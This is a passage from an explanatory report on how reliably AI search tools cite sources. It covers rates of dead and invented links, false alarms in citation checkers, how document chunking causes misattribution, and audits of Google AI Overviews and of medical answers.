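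| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links did not resolve, and 3% to 13% were nonexistent. As a group, the two deep research agents, which search in many rounds and write long reports, had a higher share of nonexistent links (10.7%) than the eight models that ran a single search (4.8%).

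That comparison mostly reflects Gemini's agent, which supplied 73% of the deep research links and had the highest rate of all. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight single-search models. The researchers suggest that an agent may blend the patterns of several addresses it has retrieved, and that OpenAI's agent may have been limited to citing pages it had visited. They couldn't check either idea without access to the systems.

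Four OpenAI models produced about 109 dead links between them, and the archive had no copy of any, so none counted as stale. If each dead link had a 10% chance of being stale, the chance of finding none among 109 would be about 1 in 100,000. Rao and colleagues consider the absence of stale links consistent with models writing addresses without relying on their search results. By contrast, 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent were stale, as one would expect from a system that reads an index containing some old pages.

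In the ExpertQA results, 8.2% of addresses did not resolve, ranging from 5.4% for business questions to 11.4% for theology. These figures are less relevant to addresses written from memory, because the researchers took the addresses from the data that the companies' search tools returned, not from the text of the answers. A model can't have invented them, so the failures mainly reflect outdated search results and the limits of automated checking.

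### False alarms in link and reference checks

Rao and colleagues call their rates conservative lower bounds, partly because they didn't count pages that refused access to their software, a few of which may have been dead. However, "lower bound" is too strong a label for the 3–13% estimate of nonexistent addresses, because gaps in the Wayback Machine's archive push it up. If the *Courier* deletes an article that the archive never saved, a correct but outdated link to it counts as an invention. The researchers acknowledge this in a footnote.

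Link checks can also count live pages as dead. The researchers' main method counted failed connections as non-resolving, but when they opened 65 such addresses in a real browser, about half were live or merely blocked. Reddit was a bigger problem because it limits bulk requests, and GPT-5.1's ExpertQA results included 15,273 Reddit links. The researchers treated all of these as live after spot checks, which gave GPT-5.1 a non-resolving rate of 8.5%. The rate rises to 10.4% if the Reddit links are left out and to 26.7% if they are all counted as dead.

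A citation check can flag real citations as fabricated if its index is incomplete. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes a check of legal citations against an index of laws that judges had cited. The check flagged 54 different citations as fabricated, but all 54 were real. With a more complete index, it flagged four, two of which were confirmed fabrications. An earlier version of the paper reported that 13–21% of citations were hallucinated; the revised estimate is at most a fraction of a percent.

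İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, likewise reversed an earlier result. In the paper's first version, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models couldn't be traced, and treated this as a sign of widespread fabrication. İlter then checked the references in the surveys' source files against several databases, searched again for the doubtful ones and judged them by hand, and found that none of the 939 "phantom" citations was a fabricated reference.

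One cause of the false alarms was a search pattern that copied extra text after a valid identifier, which made the lookup fail. The original software had also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. The new audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%, and nine of them were in papers that the first version had missed entirely. Most of the 13 were hybrids that combined a real work's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue. An automated comparison of authors caught only two of the nine hybrids.

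The same kind of extraction error could affect link checks. Rao and colleagues used a search pattern to pull the DRBench links out of the answers, and a stray character at the end of a real address would make it look both dead and unarchived. This is one reason to be careful with the results for the four OpenAI models. Inspecting those models' 109 dead links by hand could settle whether extraction errors affected them.

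Language models don't solve the problem of false alarms either. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), a model with web search checked 75 references that an automated process had classed as hallucinated and found eight were real. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged nearly half of the legitimate citations in another test. At that rate, checking İlter's 9,012 references, 13 of which were fabricated, would produce about 4,500 false alarms.

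### Lower rates from two search-marketing companies

Two companies that sell software for improving a website's visibility in search found far fewer dead links. Law (2025) reported on 16 million addresses in *New Study* for one of them, Ahrefs. Of the addresses ChatGPT cited, 2.38% returned a "not found" (404) error. The rate was 0.87% for Perplexity, 0.86% for Gemini and 0.54% for Copilot. Only ChatGPT's rate was well above the 0.84% for Google's top 20 search results. In a separate test of clicked links, the rates were 1.01% for ChatGPT and 0.15% for Google.

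*ChatGPT is twice as likely to lead users to broken links* (Deda, 2025) gave lower figures from SE Ranking. Of 145,463 addresses that ChatGPT cited, 1.22% returned a 404 error. For Google, the rates were 0.87% in AI Mode, 0.65% in ordinary search results and 0.56% in AI Overviews.

These figures differ from those of Rao and colleagues partly because the studies define a dead link differently. The companies counted only 404 errors in their headline rates, while Rao and colleagues also counted server errors and failed connections. Ahrefs could check only addresses already in its crawler's database, which contained 62% of those ChatGPT cited. An invented address that no website has ever linked to would be missing from that database, so Ahrefs probably undercounted invented addresses.

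SE Ranking had no such restriction and still found a low rate, so the choice of questions and answers probably matters too. It used 100,000 prompts based on specific search phrases, for which the search tool may have supplied most of the links. The DRBench questions require long research reports, and the researchers collected every address in the text, including any the model wrote itself. Neither company separated stale links from nonexistent ones. ChatGPT's share of dead links was higher than that of ordinary Google results by about 1.5 percentage points in Ahrefs' data and 0.6 in SE Ranking's, which roughly indicates how many dead links ChatGPT adds.

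Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. Ahrefs uses its report to advertise its analytics tool and a planned filter for finding invented addresses, and SE Ranking advises website owners to monitor how AI tools cite them. Neither exaggerates the problem, though. Law notes that AI assistants supplied only 0.25% of an average website's traffic, and Deda concludes that broken links are no longer the crisis they once were.

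Invented addresses can also spread. SE Ranking found that over three months ChatGPT had sent visitors to about 70 missing pages on SE Ranking's site, and that other websites linked to around 20 of them. Once other pages include a false address, a crawler can collect it, so finding an address in a database doesn't show that the page ever existed.

### Links from models released in 2026

In at least one test, almost all the links given by models from early 2026 worked. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a web search tool and 130 research questions, then checked the links in the models' reports. Only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed, while 97.2% of Claude Opus 4.6's links and 94.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's worked. Some of the failed links probably led to real pages, because the researchers also counted paywalls and blocked access as failures.

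Longer research didn't produce more broken links. The researchers varied the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and at least 92% of links worked at every setting, with no steady decline as the limit rose. This is evidence against the idea that many rounds of searching inevitably lead to invented addresses. It also fits Chen and Koudas's finding that every address ChatGPT cited in their replay came from its search results. But both teams ran models through their own software, so the public products may behave differently.

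### Checking links before answering

A tool can also check its links before the user sees them. Rao and colleagues wrote a small program called urlhealth that requests an address and classifies it as live, stale, probably nonexistent, or unknown. They let three models use it to replace bad links while answering 435 of the ExpertQA questions.

| Model | Non-resolving in the full ExpertQA set | Non-resolving before repair | Non-resolving after repair |
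|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 8.5% | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2% | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.4% | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The first two columns differ because the repair experiment used a fifth of the questions and a narrower definition of a dead link. The program counts only 404 errors as dead and puts other failures in the unknown group, which could explain why Claude's starting rate was lower. The narrower definition doesn't explain why the other two starting rates were higher. That must be due to the different questions or some other change in how the researchers counted links.

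The final rates also make the results look slightly better than they are, because 10% to 20% of the links ended up in the unknown group. In a sample of unknown links from before the repair, 11% were dead. If the same share of unknown links were dead after the repair, about 3% of the links from GPT-5.1 and Claude would still be dead. The improvement is still large, particularly for GPT-5.1.

A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did much worse with the same program. It ran the checks but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, for up to 14 rounds. At the end, 7.5% of its links were still not live. Developers could avoid this by having software remove flagged links instead of relying on the model to do it.

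A link check also doesn't show whether a page supports the claim. Suppose Claude cites the right *Courier* article with one wrong digit in the address. The check fails, and Claude may search again and find the news portal's reprint, which passes, leaving the answer with a working link to the wrong source. Rao and colleagues measured only whether links worked, so their results don't show how often a repair made the attribution worse.

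### Allowing only visited addresses

To prevent the problem, Rao and colleagues also propose letting a model cite only pages it has visited. Software would record each page the model opened and reject any other address. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a research agent that keeps a suitable record, a numbered list of every address its component agents have verified. Citation markers have much the same effect when software looks up their addresses in its own list.

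A rule that a model may cite only addresses the software has opened would stop it from citing an address it had made up, unless that address happened to open. The rule would also remove most stale links, because the software would have opened each page shortly before the model cited it. However, the model could no longer cite a correct address from memory without opening it first. The software would also need to recognize different forms of the same address, such as one with a tracking code at the end, or it would reject links to pages the model had read.

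Neither repair guarantees that a link leads to the right page. Some websites forward a bad address to their home page or to another story, as *The Atlantic* did, and others display a "not found" message without sending an error code. A visited page can also be a reprint or lack the fact beside the link. In the tests by Onweller and colleagues, 100% of the links that GPT-5.4 gave across the 130 questions worked, after rounding, but a language model used as a judge rated only 48% of GPT-5.4's claims as supported by the cited pages.

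## Laboratory experiments on splitting documents

If a model received a passage without the text around it, the link in its answer may work but lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. Outsiders can't see how public AI search tools split web pages, so researchers build their own retrieval pipelines, change one step at a time, and measure whether the software still finds the right passage.

### How software chooses the cuts

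An embedding contains the same number of values whether it represents a sentence or a book, so a single embedding for a long report mixes many subjects. Embedding models also have a maximum input length, which for some is 8,192 tokens, or about ten pages. Software therefore splits long documents into chunks and gives each chunk its own embedding. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* that small chunks may lack the context to match a question, while large ones dilute the relevant sentence with other material.

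The simplest method splits a document after a fixed number of tokens, such as 256, even in the middle of a sentence. Neighboring chunks can overlap to reduce the effect of these cuts. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) describes 256-token chunks that each share 64 tokens with the next. It also describes "small-to-big" retrieval, in which the software searches small chunks but gives the model a longer passage that contains the match.

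Other methods follow the document's structure and cut at the end of a sentence, paragraph or section. The resulting chunks aren't always a usable size. In the Thai laws that *StrucChunk* (2026) examined, 29.6% of sections were longer than the limit for a fixed-size chunk. Software can also split by meaning. It compares the embeddings of neighboring sentences and cuts where the similarity drops, or uses a language model to mark where the topic changes.

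### What a cut can remove

Any of these methods can separate a sentence from something a reader needs to understand it. The examples in this table are invented.

| What the cut removes | The chunk on its own | What the rest of the document adds |
|---|---|---|
| The subject of a pronoun | "It will close its northern depot." | The sentence before is about Hartwell |
| A date | "Sunday services will stop next month." | The notice is from 2019 |
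| A condition | "Routes 4 and 9 will close." | This happens only if the council ends its subsidy |
| A negation | "Redline plans to sell its buses." | The heading is "Rumors that are not true" |
| The speaker | "The new timetable is a disgrace." | A union official said it |
| The document's identity | "Passengers must show a ticket on request." | Two companies use the same sentence in their rules |

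If splitting a document separates a passage from the detail that identified the document, the software may retrieve a passage from the wrong document. Even when the software finds the right document, the model may misread the passage and cite the document for something it doesn't say.

A missing subject also makes a claim impossible to check. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) gives the example of a chatbot answering "he was 25 years old". Nobody can judge whether a source supports that sentence without knowing that the earlier conversation was about George Harrison's first solo album.

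### Two annual reports from one template

Suppose Hartwell and Redline write their annual reports from the same template. Each report names its company only on the cover, and after that uses "the company" or no subject at all. A user asks, "How much did Hartwell's fare revenue grow in 2025?" The answer is in Hartwell's report: "Fare revenue grew by 3% over the previous year." The matching sentence in Redline's report is "Fare revenue grew by 8% in 2025."

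To keep the arithmetic short, each embedding in this example has three numbers, one for fare growth, one for the year 2025 and one for Hartwell. The numbers in real embeddings don't have such neat meanings. The question's embedding is (0.8, 0.4, 0.4). The last number is zero for both chunks because neither names Hartwell.

| Chunk | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Hartwell: grew by 3% over the previous year | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.72 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.76 |
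| Redline: grew by 8% in 2025 | (0.9, 0.4, 0) | 0.72 + 0.16 + 0 = 0.88 |

Redline's chunk is the best match because it mentions the year. If the software passes only that chunk to the model, without the report's title, the model receives a question about Hartwell and a sentence about 8% growth. It then generates an answer that Hartwell's fare revenue grew by 8% in 2025, with a citation linking to Redline's report. The figure is wrong, and the cited report doesn't cover Hartwell's revenue.

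If the software adds each report's title to its chunks before computing the embeddings, Hartwell's chunk might become (0.8, 0.3, 0.5), which scores 0.64 + 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.96. Redline's might become (0.8, 0.4, 0), which scores 0.80. The right report now ranks first, and if the software also includes the title in the prompt, the model can identify whose figure it is.

### A critic's argument under the author's name

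A title doesn't help when the missing detail is who holds an opinion. Suppose a *Courier* columnist, Joan Marsh, defends the council's bus subsidy under the headline "Who pays for the last bus?" Her third paragraph reads, "Opponents of the subsidy make a simple case." The fourth gives that case: "Most rural buses run nearly empty. The council would help more people by repairing the roads." In the fifth, Marsh starts to explain why the opponents are wrong.

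A user asks what Marsh thinks of the subsidy. The software retrieves only the fourth paragraph, with the headline and Marsh's name attached. The model answers that Marsh wants the council to spend the money on roads, and cites the column.

The link opens the right page, and software that displays the cited text would show Marsh's exact words. Adding the author's name has made the mistake more likely, because hers is the only name in the chunk. An overlap that reached back to the third paragraph would probably prevent the mistake, as would small-to-big retrieval if the longer passage included the paragraphs on either side.

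### Retrieval from the wrong contract

Legal collections contain many near-identical documents. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) measured how often software retrieved text from the wrong document. They used questions with known answers in four collections: non-disclosure agreements, privacy policies, merger agreements and general contracts. Their baseline system split each document into non-overlapping 500-character chunks and ranked the chunks by similarity to the question.

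For the non-disclosure agreements, more than 95% of the retrieved chunks came from the wrong contract. The pool had 362 documents, so if they were all the same length, 99.7% of chunks picked at random would have come from the wrong one. The software did little better than chance at finding the right contract, although the example question in the paper names the company.

The mismatch rate is the percentage of retrieved chunks that come from the wrong document, so it depends partly on how many chunks the software retrieves. Reuter and colleagues tried from 1 to 64. If a contract has only 20 chunks and the software retrieves 64, at least 44 must come from other contracts, so even a perfect system would have a mismatch rate of 69%. A high rate therefore doesn't mean that the same share of answers would be wrong.

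To reduce the mismatch, the researchers had a language model summarize each document in about 150 characters, then added the summary to every chunk from that document. This roughly halved the mismatch rate, although an average of 19% of chunks still came from the wrong document. Summaries that legal experts helped design, with details such as the contract's length and governing law, worked no better overall. The researchers suggest that so much detail may outweigh the chunk's own content when one embedding has to represent both.

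One of their examples contains both kinds of error. The question was whether an agreement with Evelozcity let the recipient independently develop similar information. The baseline retrieved the heading of another company's agreement. With the short summary added, the top result was the correct clause from the Evelozcity agreement, describing information that the recipient "independently developed". But the chunk started partway through a list, and the list's introduction, which states that the confidentiality obligations "shall not apply", was in a different chunk. A model given only the retrieved chunk would lack the text needed to determine whether the contract allowed or restricted independent development.

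Company filings cause similar problems. *Fin-RATE* (2026) tested models on filings from 43 US-listed companies. For 57.6% of questions that compared companies, the search did not find material on every company. A model may then have evidence about only one of the two companies it has to compare, and it may fill in the missing information. In one answer, a model attributed Houston's improved finances to another company, CADIZ, whose cash position had worsened.

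Retrieval accounts for much of the failure, but GPT-5 also made many mistakes when it was given the correct passages. With those passages and web search, it answered 44% of the comparison questions correctly, compared with 83% for human experts. In a smaller sample where it had to rely on retrieved passages, its best result was 11%.

### Writing a note for every chunk

Anthropic published a more expensive remedy, contextual retrieval, in 2024. For each chunk, a language model receives the chunk and the whole document and writes a short note, usually 50 to 100 tokens, that places the chunk within the document. For the sentence about revenue growing by 3%, the note names the company, ACME, and the quarter. Software adds the note to the chunk before computing its embedding and indexing its keywords.

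Anthropic tested the method on code, fiction and scientific papers, and measured how often relevant material was missing from the top 20 chunks:

| System | Relevant material missed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | 5.7% |
| Embeddings with notes | 3.7% |
| The same, plus keyword matching with notes | 2.9% |
| The same, plus a reranker | 1.9% |

Only the drop from 5.7% to 3.7%, about a third fewer misses, can be attributed to the notes alone, because the last two systems also added other search methods.

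Anthropic also tried adding a general summary of the document to each chunk and saw "very limited gains", whereas Reuter and colleagues halved their error rate that way. The difference may lie in the documents, since a summary that names the parties is very useful for telling near-identical contracts apart but adds less to a chapter of a novel, which is already easy to distinguish from other books.

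### Embedding the document before splitting it

*Late Chunking* (Günther, Mohr and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that needs no written notes. An embedding model normally turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects the surrounding text, then averages those lists. In ordinary splitting, the model processes one chunk at a time. In late chunking, it processes the whole document, or as much as it can take, and the software then averages the lists within each chunk. The numbers for the word "it" can therefore reflect a company named several sentences earlier.

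The researchers compared the methods on a fictional report about ACME and a question about its revenue growth in the second quarter of 2023. Higher scores mean a closer match:

| Sentence | Ordinary splitting | Contextual retrieval | Late chunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opening, which names ACME and the quarter but gives no growth figure | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| The answer, which gives the 3% but not the company | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

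In a test on one short invented document, ordinary splitting scored the sentence that answered the question far below the one that only introduced the report. On four standard test collections, late chunking improved the average score by 1.5 to 1.9 points out of 100.

Late chunking changes only the embedding. The text in the prompt stays the same, so it can include the right sentence without identifying the company that sentence describes. Contextual retrieval produces a note that Anthropic suggests including in the prompt, clearly separated from the original text.

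*Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) tested both methods on documents that researchers had made difficult on purpose. For one test, a language model rewrote passages about football so that only the first passage of each document named its subject. The score depends on where the right passage appears among the top ten results. With one right passage, it is:

score = 100 / log₂(rank + 1)

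A passage ranked first scores 100, one ranked third scores 50 and one ranked tenth scores 29. Passages ranked below tenth score zero. The table gives average scores for three of the tests.

| Test | Ordinary splitting | Contextual retrieval | Late chunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, with the subject removed | 19.1 | 53.9 | 54.6 |
| An insurance document whose sections are ambiguous on their own | 12.4 | 100.0 | 41.0 |
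| Medical questions about Covid-19 | 61.7 | 60.7 | 40.0 |

The football result is good evidence that a missing subject harms retrieval, because the researchers removed the subject themselves. The result probably overstates the problem on ordinary web pages, which tend to repeat their subject. In the Covid-19 test, many questions shared technical terms with the right passage, and late chunking added noise. The researchers recovered most of the lost performance by training the embedding model to keep passages from the same document distinct.

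Zhou and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Late chunking improved the average score for finding the right document in a collection by 3% to 6%, depending on the embedding model, but lowered the average score for finding a passage within a book by 4% to 53%. They suspect that the shared context makes chunks from one book look too much alike. An AI search tool with this weakness might link to the right report but answer from the wrong page.

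### Sentences that stand alone

Software can also rewrite a sentence so that readers can understand it out of context, without changing its meaning. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) defined this task in *Decontextualization* and trained models to do it with examples from Wikipedia. For instance, "The company cut a tenth of its rural routes last year" would become "Hartwell cut a tenth of its rural routes in 2025", which is safe to store and retrieve separately.

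A related method uses a language model to break a document into single facts and indexes each one. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, it scored 18% to 22% lower than splitting by paragraph at finding documents in a collection, probably because such short chunks lose the wider topic.

Rewriting can also cause wrong citations by adding errors to the index. If the model that rewrites the *Courier*'s sentence inserts "Redline" by mistake, any later answer can repeat the error and cite the *Courier* for it, even if the model writing the answer reads the indexed text correctly.

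### Whether the extra work is worthwhile

Two studies from 2026 suggest that simple splitting is often good enough. *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani and Moslonka, 2026) varied chunk size and the overlap between chunks in a system that answered questions from Wikipedia. Overlap made no measurable difference to the answers. Splitting at the ends of sentences worked as well as splitting by meaning until the prompt contained more than about 5,000 tokens of retrieved text.

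*When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on collections of up to 6 million documents. The methods that needed more computation rarely did better. With one embedding model and a million Wikipedia pages, fixed-length chunks put 94.7% of the right documents in the top 100 results. Adding the page title gave 95.0%, and contextual retrieval gave 94.3%.

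Caspari and colleagues scored systems by document, so their result doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's. A system got full credit for finding any chunk of the right page, even an opening paragraph that named the subject but didn't answer the question. Contextual retrieval is meant to make the later paragraphs easier to find, so this test could easily miss its main benefit. *Context is Gold* makes a related criticism of standard tests, whose passages usually make sense on their own.

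The costs differ much more than the scores:

| Remedy | Extra work | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% overlap | More chunks to store and search | 1.25 times as many chunks |
| Title on every chunk | A few more tokens per chunk | No model calls |
| Summary on every chunk | One model call per document | No price reported |
| Contextual retrieval | One model call per chunk | $1.02 per million tokens of documents in 2024; an estimated $9.60 to $14.73 for 10,000 Wikipedia pages in 2026 |
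| Late chunking | More memory during indexing | 16 milliseconds per document, against 18 for ordinary splitting and 1,891 for contextual retrieval |
| Cuts chosen by a language model | Model calls for every document | 1.1 documents per second, against 1,854 for splitting at paragraphs |
| Separate facts | Model calls, and many more chunks | No price reported |

By the 2026 estimate, contextual retrieval would cost roughly $1,000 to $1,500 for a million pages. A law firm could afford that for its own files. A search engine would have to pay for billions of pages, and pay again whenever one changed, so cheaper methods such as adding the title are more plausible at that scale.

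Few studies directly compare contextual retrieval and late chunking, the two best-known remedies. *Reconstructing Context* (2025) tested both on a fifth of one dataset and found contextual retrieval better overall. But its version of contextual retrieval also used keyword matching and a reranker, which could explain the difference.

### From retrieval scores to public tools

These scores can't be converted into rates of wrong citations. Reuter and colleagues, for instance, tested retrieval without generating answers. When a model generates an answer, it may leave out a clause from the wrong contract because the clause names another company, or it may misinterpret the right clause. A one-third drop in missed passages could therefore reduce wrong citations by more than a third or by less.

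The laboratory systems also leave out much of what a public tool does. Caspari and colleagues used three open embedding models, each with fewer than a billion parameters, and no reranker. A public tool can also rewrite the question, search several times, favor some websites over others and open the pages it finds. Any of these steps might reduce the effects of a poor split or make them worse. The experiments show that splitting can cause wrong citations, but measuring how often this happens in a public tool would require records of the text the tool passed to its model.

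### Long context windows

A model's context window is the amount of text it can read at once. In 2024, Anthropic advised developers with less than 200,000 tokens of documents, about 500 pages, to skip retrieval and put everything in the prompt. Some models can now read much more than that, so splitting might seem unnecessary.

The web is too large for any prompt, so a tool still has to search an index. The objection is stronger for pages the tool has already found. ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question in the replay by Chen and Koudas. If each page had 5,000 tokens, all 26 would total 130,000 tokens and fit easily in a prompt. But twenty chunks of 800 tokens total only 16,000, so a tool that read whole pages would process about eight times as much text for every question.

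As of 2026, the search tools that OpenAI and Anthropic sell to programmers can still limit what the model reads, but their documentation doesn't establish how much of each page the public chatbots read.

More text can also make answers worse. In tests by Bennani and Moslonka, quality declined once the prompt contained more than about 2,500 tokens of retrieved text, and at 10,000 tokens one measure was 4% to 5% lower. However, the model declined to answer only 11% of questions with the longer prompts, instead of 30%. They used a small model from 2024 and expect the turning point to differ between models, so this is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The mistakes GPT-5 made in *Fin-RATE* when it had the correct passages are a better reason to doubt the value of longer prompts. A longer prompt can restore the missing paragraph, but it also includes more companies, dates and speakers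 that the model could mix up.

### Search snippets as chunks

When a tool answers from search results without opening the pages, the snippets are its chunks, and the search engine determines where they start and end. Snippets work well for people deciding whether to open a page, who can then read the rest, but a model that answers from a snippet doesn't receive the rest of the page.

Snippets come with the page's title, a simple remedy that did well in the tests by Caspari and colleagues. The title usually helps identify the page, but it can mislead when the page is about two companies, as in the bus story. None of these experiments used snippets from a real search engine, so they give no estimate of how often this happens.

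A snippet can reasonably support a claim if it includes the subject, the date and any conditions. Otherwise the tool should open the page before citing it, which amounts to small-to-big retrieval with the snippet as the small chunk. If the site blocks access, the tool can look for another source or tell the user that it has read only an extract.

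## Claim-by-claim audits of public AI search tools

Researchers measure how often public AI search tools cite pages that don't support their claims by splitting the tools' answers into separate factual claims and checking each claim against the cited pages. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) started this line of work with *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, which scored AI search tools on citation recall and citation precision.

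### Citation recall and citation precision

Citation recall is the share of claims in an answer whose citations fully support them. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim beside them.

Suppose a user asks what is changing on the buses in Tarn Valley, and the answer contains five claims and six citations:

| Claim | Cited pages | Does each page support it? |
|---|---|---|
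| Redline has raised its fares. | *Courier* article; portal's reprint | Yes; yes |
| A Redline day ticket now costs £6. | Redline's list of fares; *Courier* article | Yes; no |
| Hartwell cut a tenth of its rural routes last year. | Portal's reprint | Yes |
| The council will discuss bus funding on 12 May. | Walking club's guide | No |
| Redline will buy ten electric buses. | None | No page to check |

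The first three claims have full support, so citation recall is 3/5, or 60%. Four of the six citations support their claims, so citation precision is 4/6, or 67%.

Neither number means much without the other. A tool could raise its recall by attaching every page it found to every claim, but its precision would be very low because most of those links would be useless. If it instead cited one page for one safe claim and left the rest of the answer without links, it would have perfect precision but poor recall.

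Some auditors use a looser test and compare each claim with all the pages cited anywhere in the answer. If the *Courier*'s article mentions the council meeting, the claim about 12 May passes and the score rises to 80%, even though the link beside that claim still leads to a guide to bus stops. The looser test also misses most of the errors caused by a numbering slip. In the earlier example, two of the three sentences would pass because their supporting pages are linked elsewhere in the answer.

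Both measures give the portal's reprint full credit, because they test whether a page supports a claim and ignore who reported it first.

### AI Overviews for 55,393 Google searches

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, applied the looser test to Google's AI summaries. Every day from March 13 to April 21, 2026, their software collected trending searches in 19 categories from Google Trends and entered them into Google in a browser with no history. Of the 55,393 searches, 7,583 (13.7%) produced an AI Overview. The rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for all others.

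Trending searches aren't typical searches, and about half of those in this sample were about sports. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) submitted 3,611 medical questions to Google and got an AI overview for 96% of them, compared with 27% of the health searches in the trending sample.

The overviews contained 61,212 citations, with a median of eight each. On average, 29.8% of the domains an overview cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. The sources missing from that page averaged 0.757 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, based on ratings of news sites by experts and the public, compared with 0.724 for the other cited sources. Far fewer of the missing sources were social media pages. But someone who looks for an overview's sources in the results below it will miss many of them. Chen and Koudas similarly found that Google's results were a poor guide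 to what ChatGPT had retrieved.

The citations also changed from day to day. When a search produced an overview on two different dates, the two cited exactly the same pages only 0.24% of the time, and the average Jaccard similarity between their lists of cited URLs was 0.157. The audit's findings therefore apply to AI Overviews as a group and can't be used to predict which links a user's next search will bring.

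### Omissions and contradictions

The researchers downloaded the cited pages and had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into claims. The model then gave 98,020 claims one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar, for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
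| Vague | A cited page supports it in broader terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars should end around 10:30 p.m. |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024; one page has 2023 |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon; the pages describe a flyby |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for Coachella; the pages name other sellers |

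The last three labels add up to 11.0%, the figure most summaries of the audit give. Nearly two-thirds of these are omitted claims, which may well be true, though the reader can't confirm them from the links. When a cited source contradicts a claim, either the overview or the source is wrong.

Some claims in the "vague" group had weak support. For the Oscars claim, one cited page gave 10:30 p.m. as the end time of the 2025 ceremony, and another gave the usual length of the show. A stricter auditor could have counted the claim as unsupported.

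All the claims were supported in 41.9% of the overviews, while 64 overviews had no supported claims. Xu and colleagues found that source credibility and claim accuracy were largely independent, so choosing better websites wouldn't solve the problem. Health overviews did best, with 94.8% of their claims supported, but the sample included only 74 of them.

### Why the true rate could be lower or higher than 11%

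The figure is probably too high because the researchers didn't collect text from social media and video sites, which received 14% of the citations. Of the 9,449 omitted or contradicted claims, 5,658 came from overviews that cited at least one social media or video page. If those pages supported all 5,658 claims, the overall rate would fall to 5.3%.

Changes to cited pages also cause false alarms. In the Climate category, which was mostly weather searches, only 48% of claims had support. The software often captured the cited forecast hours or days after the overview appeared, when the temperatures had changed. For these reasons WashU, the researchers' university, describes 11% as an upper limit.

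A claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, so the figure is an upper limit only on the share of claims that no cited page supports. The share of claims whose own link doesn't support them could be higher.

The model also left some of the text unchecked. Two people compared its list of claims with 100 of the overviews and found that only 24 of its 1,379 claims were faulty, but it had missed 273 facts, about one in six. Its instructions also told it to skip advice, so it would not have listed a line such as "take the tablet with food", which makes the good result for health less reassuring.

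### Medical answers in SourceCheckup

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 common medical questions, producing 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Its software, SourceCheckup, splits each answer into statements and checks them against the sources the model gave.

Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses lacked full support, and some sources contradicted the answer. GPT-4o with web search is the most relevant case for AI search tools. About 30% of its statements had no support, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o, so these rates mainly show how a search-equipped model did on medical questions at that time.

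### How far to trust an automatic judge

Both teams used language models as judges because people can't read tens of thousands of claims and pages. A Google spokesperson criticized another analysis of AI Overviews, which used a model called HallOumi as its judge, because "it uses one AI to grade another", according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). Both teams compared their judges with people, though the objection is reasonable when nobody has done so.

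Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* reports that, in an early version of SourceCheckup, GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of a group of physicians more often than the physicians agreed with one another. This is encouraging, but a consensus is easier to match than an individual because it smooths out individual mistakes. The physicians' disagreement also shows that even experts can differ about whether a medical source supports a statement.

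For the AI Overviews audit, two people re-labeled 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label, and settled their disagreements. They agreed with the model on 98, including all 60 verdicts of "ambiguous", "incorrect" or "omitted". That is a good result, but the sample is so small that the model could still have an error rate of up to about 14% on a label where it got all 20 right.

The model made two errors, one "clear" verdict and one "vague" verdict, and was too generous both times. "Clear" claims are so common that if one in 20 were really unsupported, the overall rate of unsupported claims would be about 15% instead of 11%. The rate wouldn't change if the reviewers only thought the "clear" claim should have been "vague".

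The check on omitted claims may also be weaker than it looks. The reviewers worked from the pages that the model had matched to each claim, and its instructions were to list none when no page mentioned the claim. Unless the reviewers also read the other cited pages, they couldn't have noticed a supporting sentence that the model had missed.

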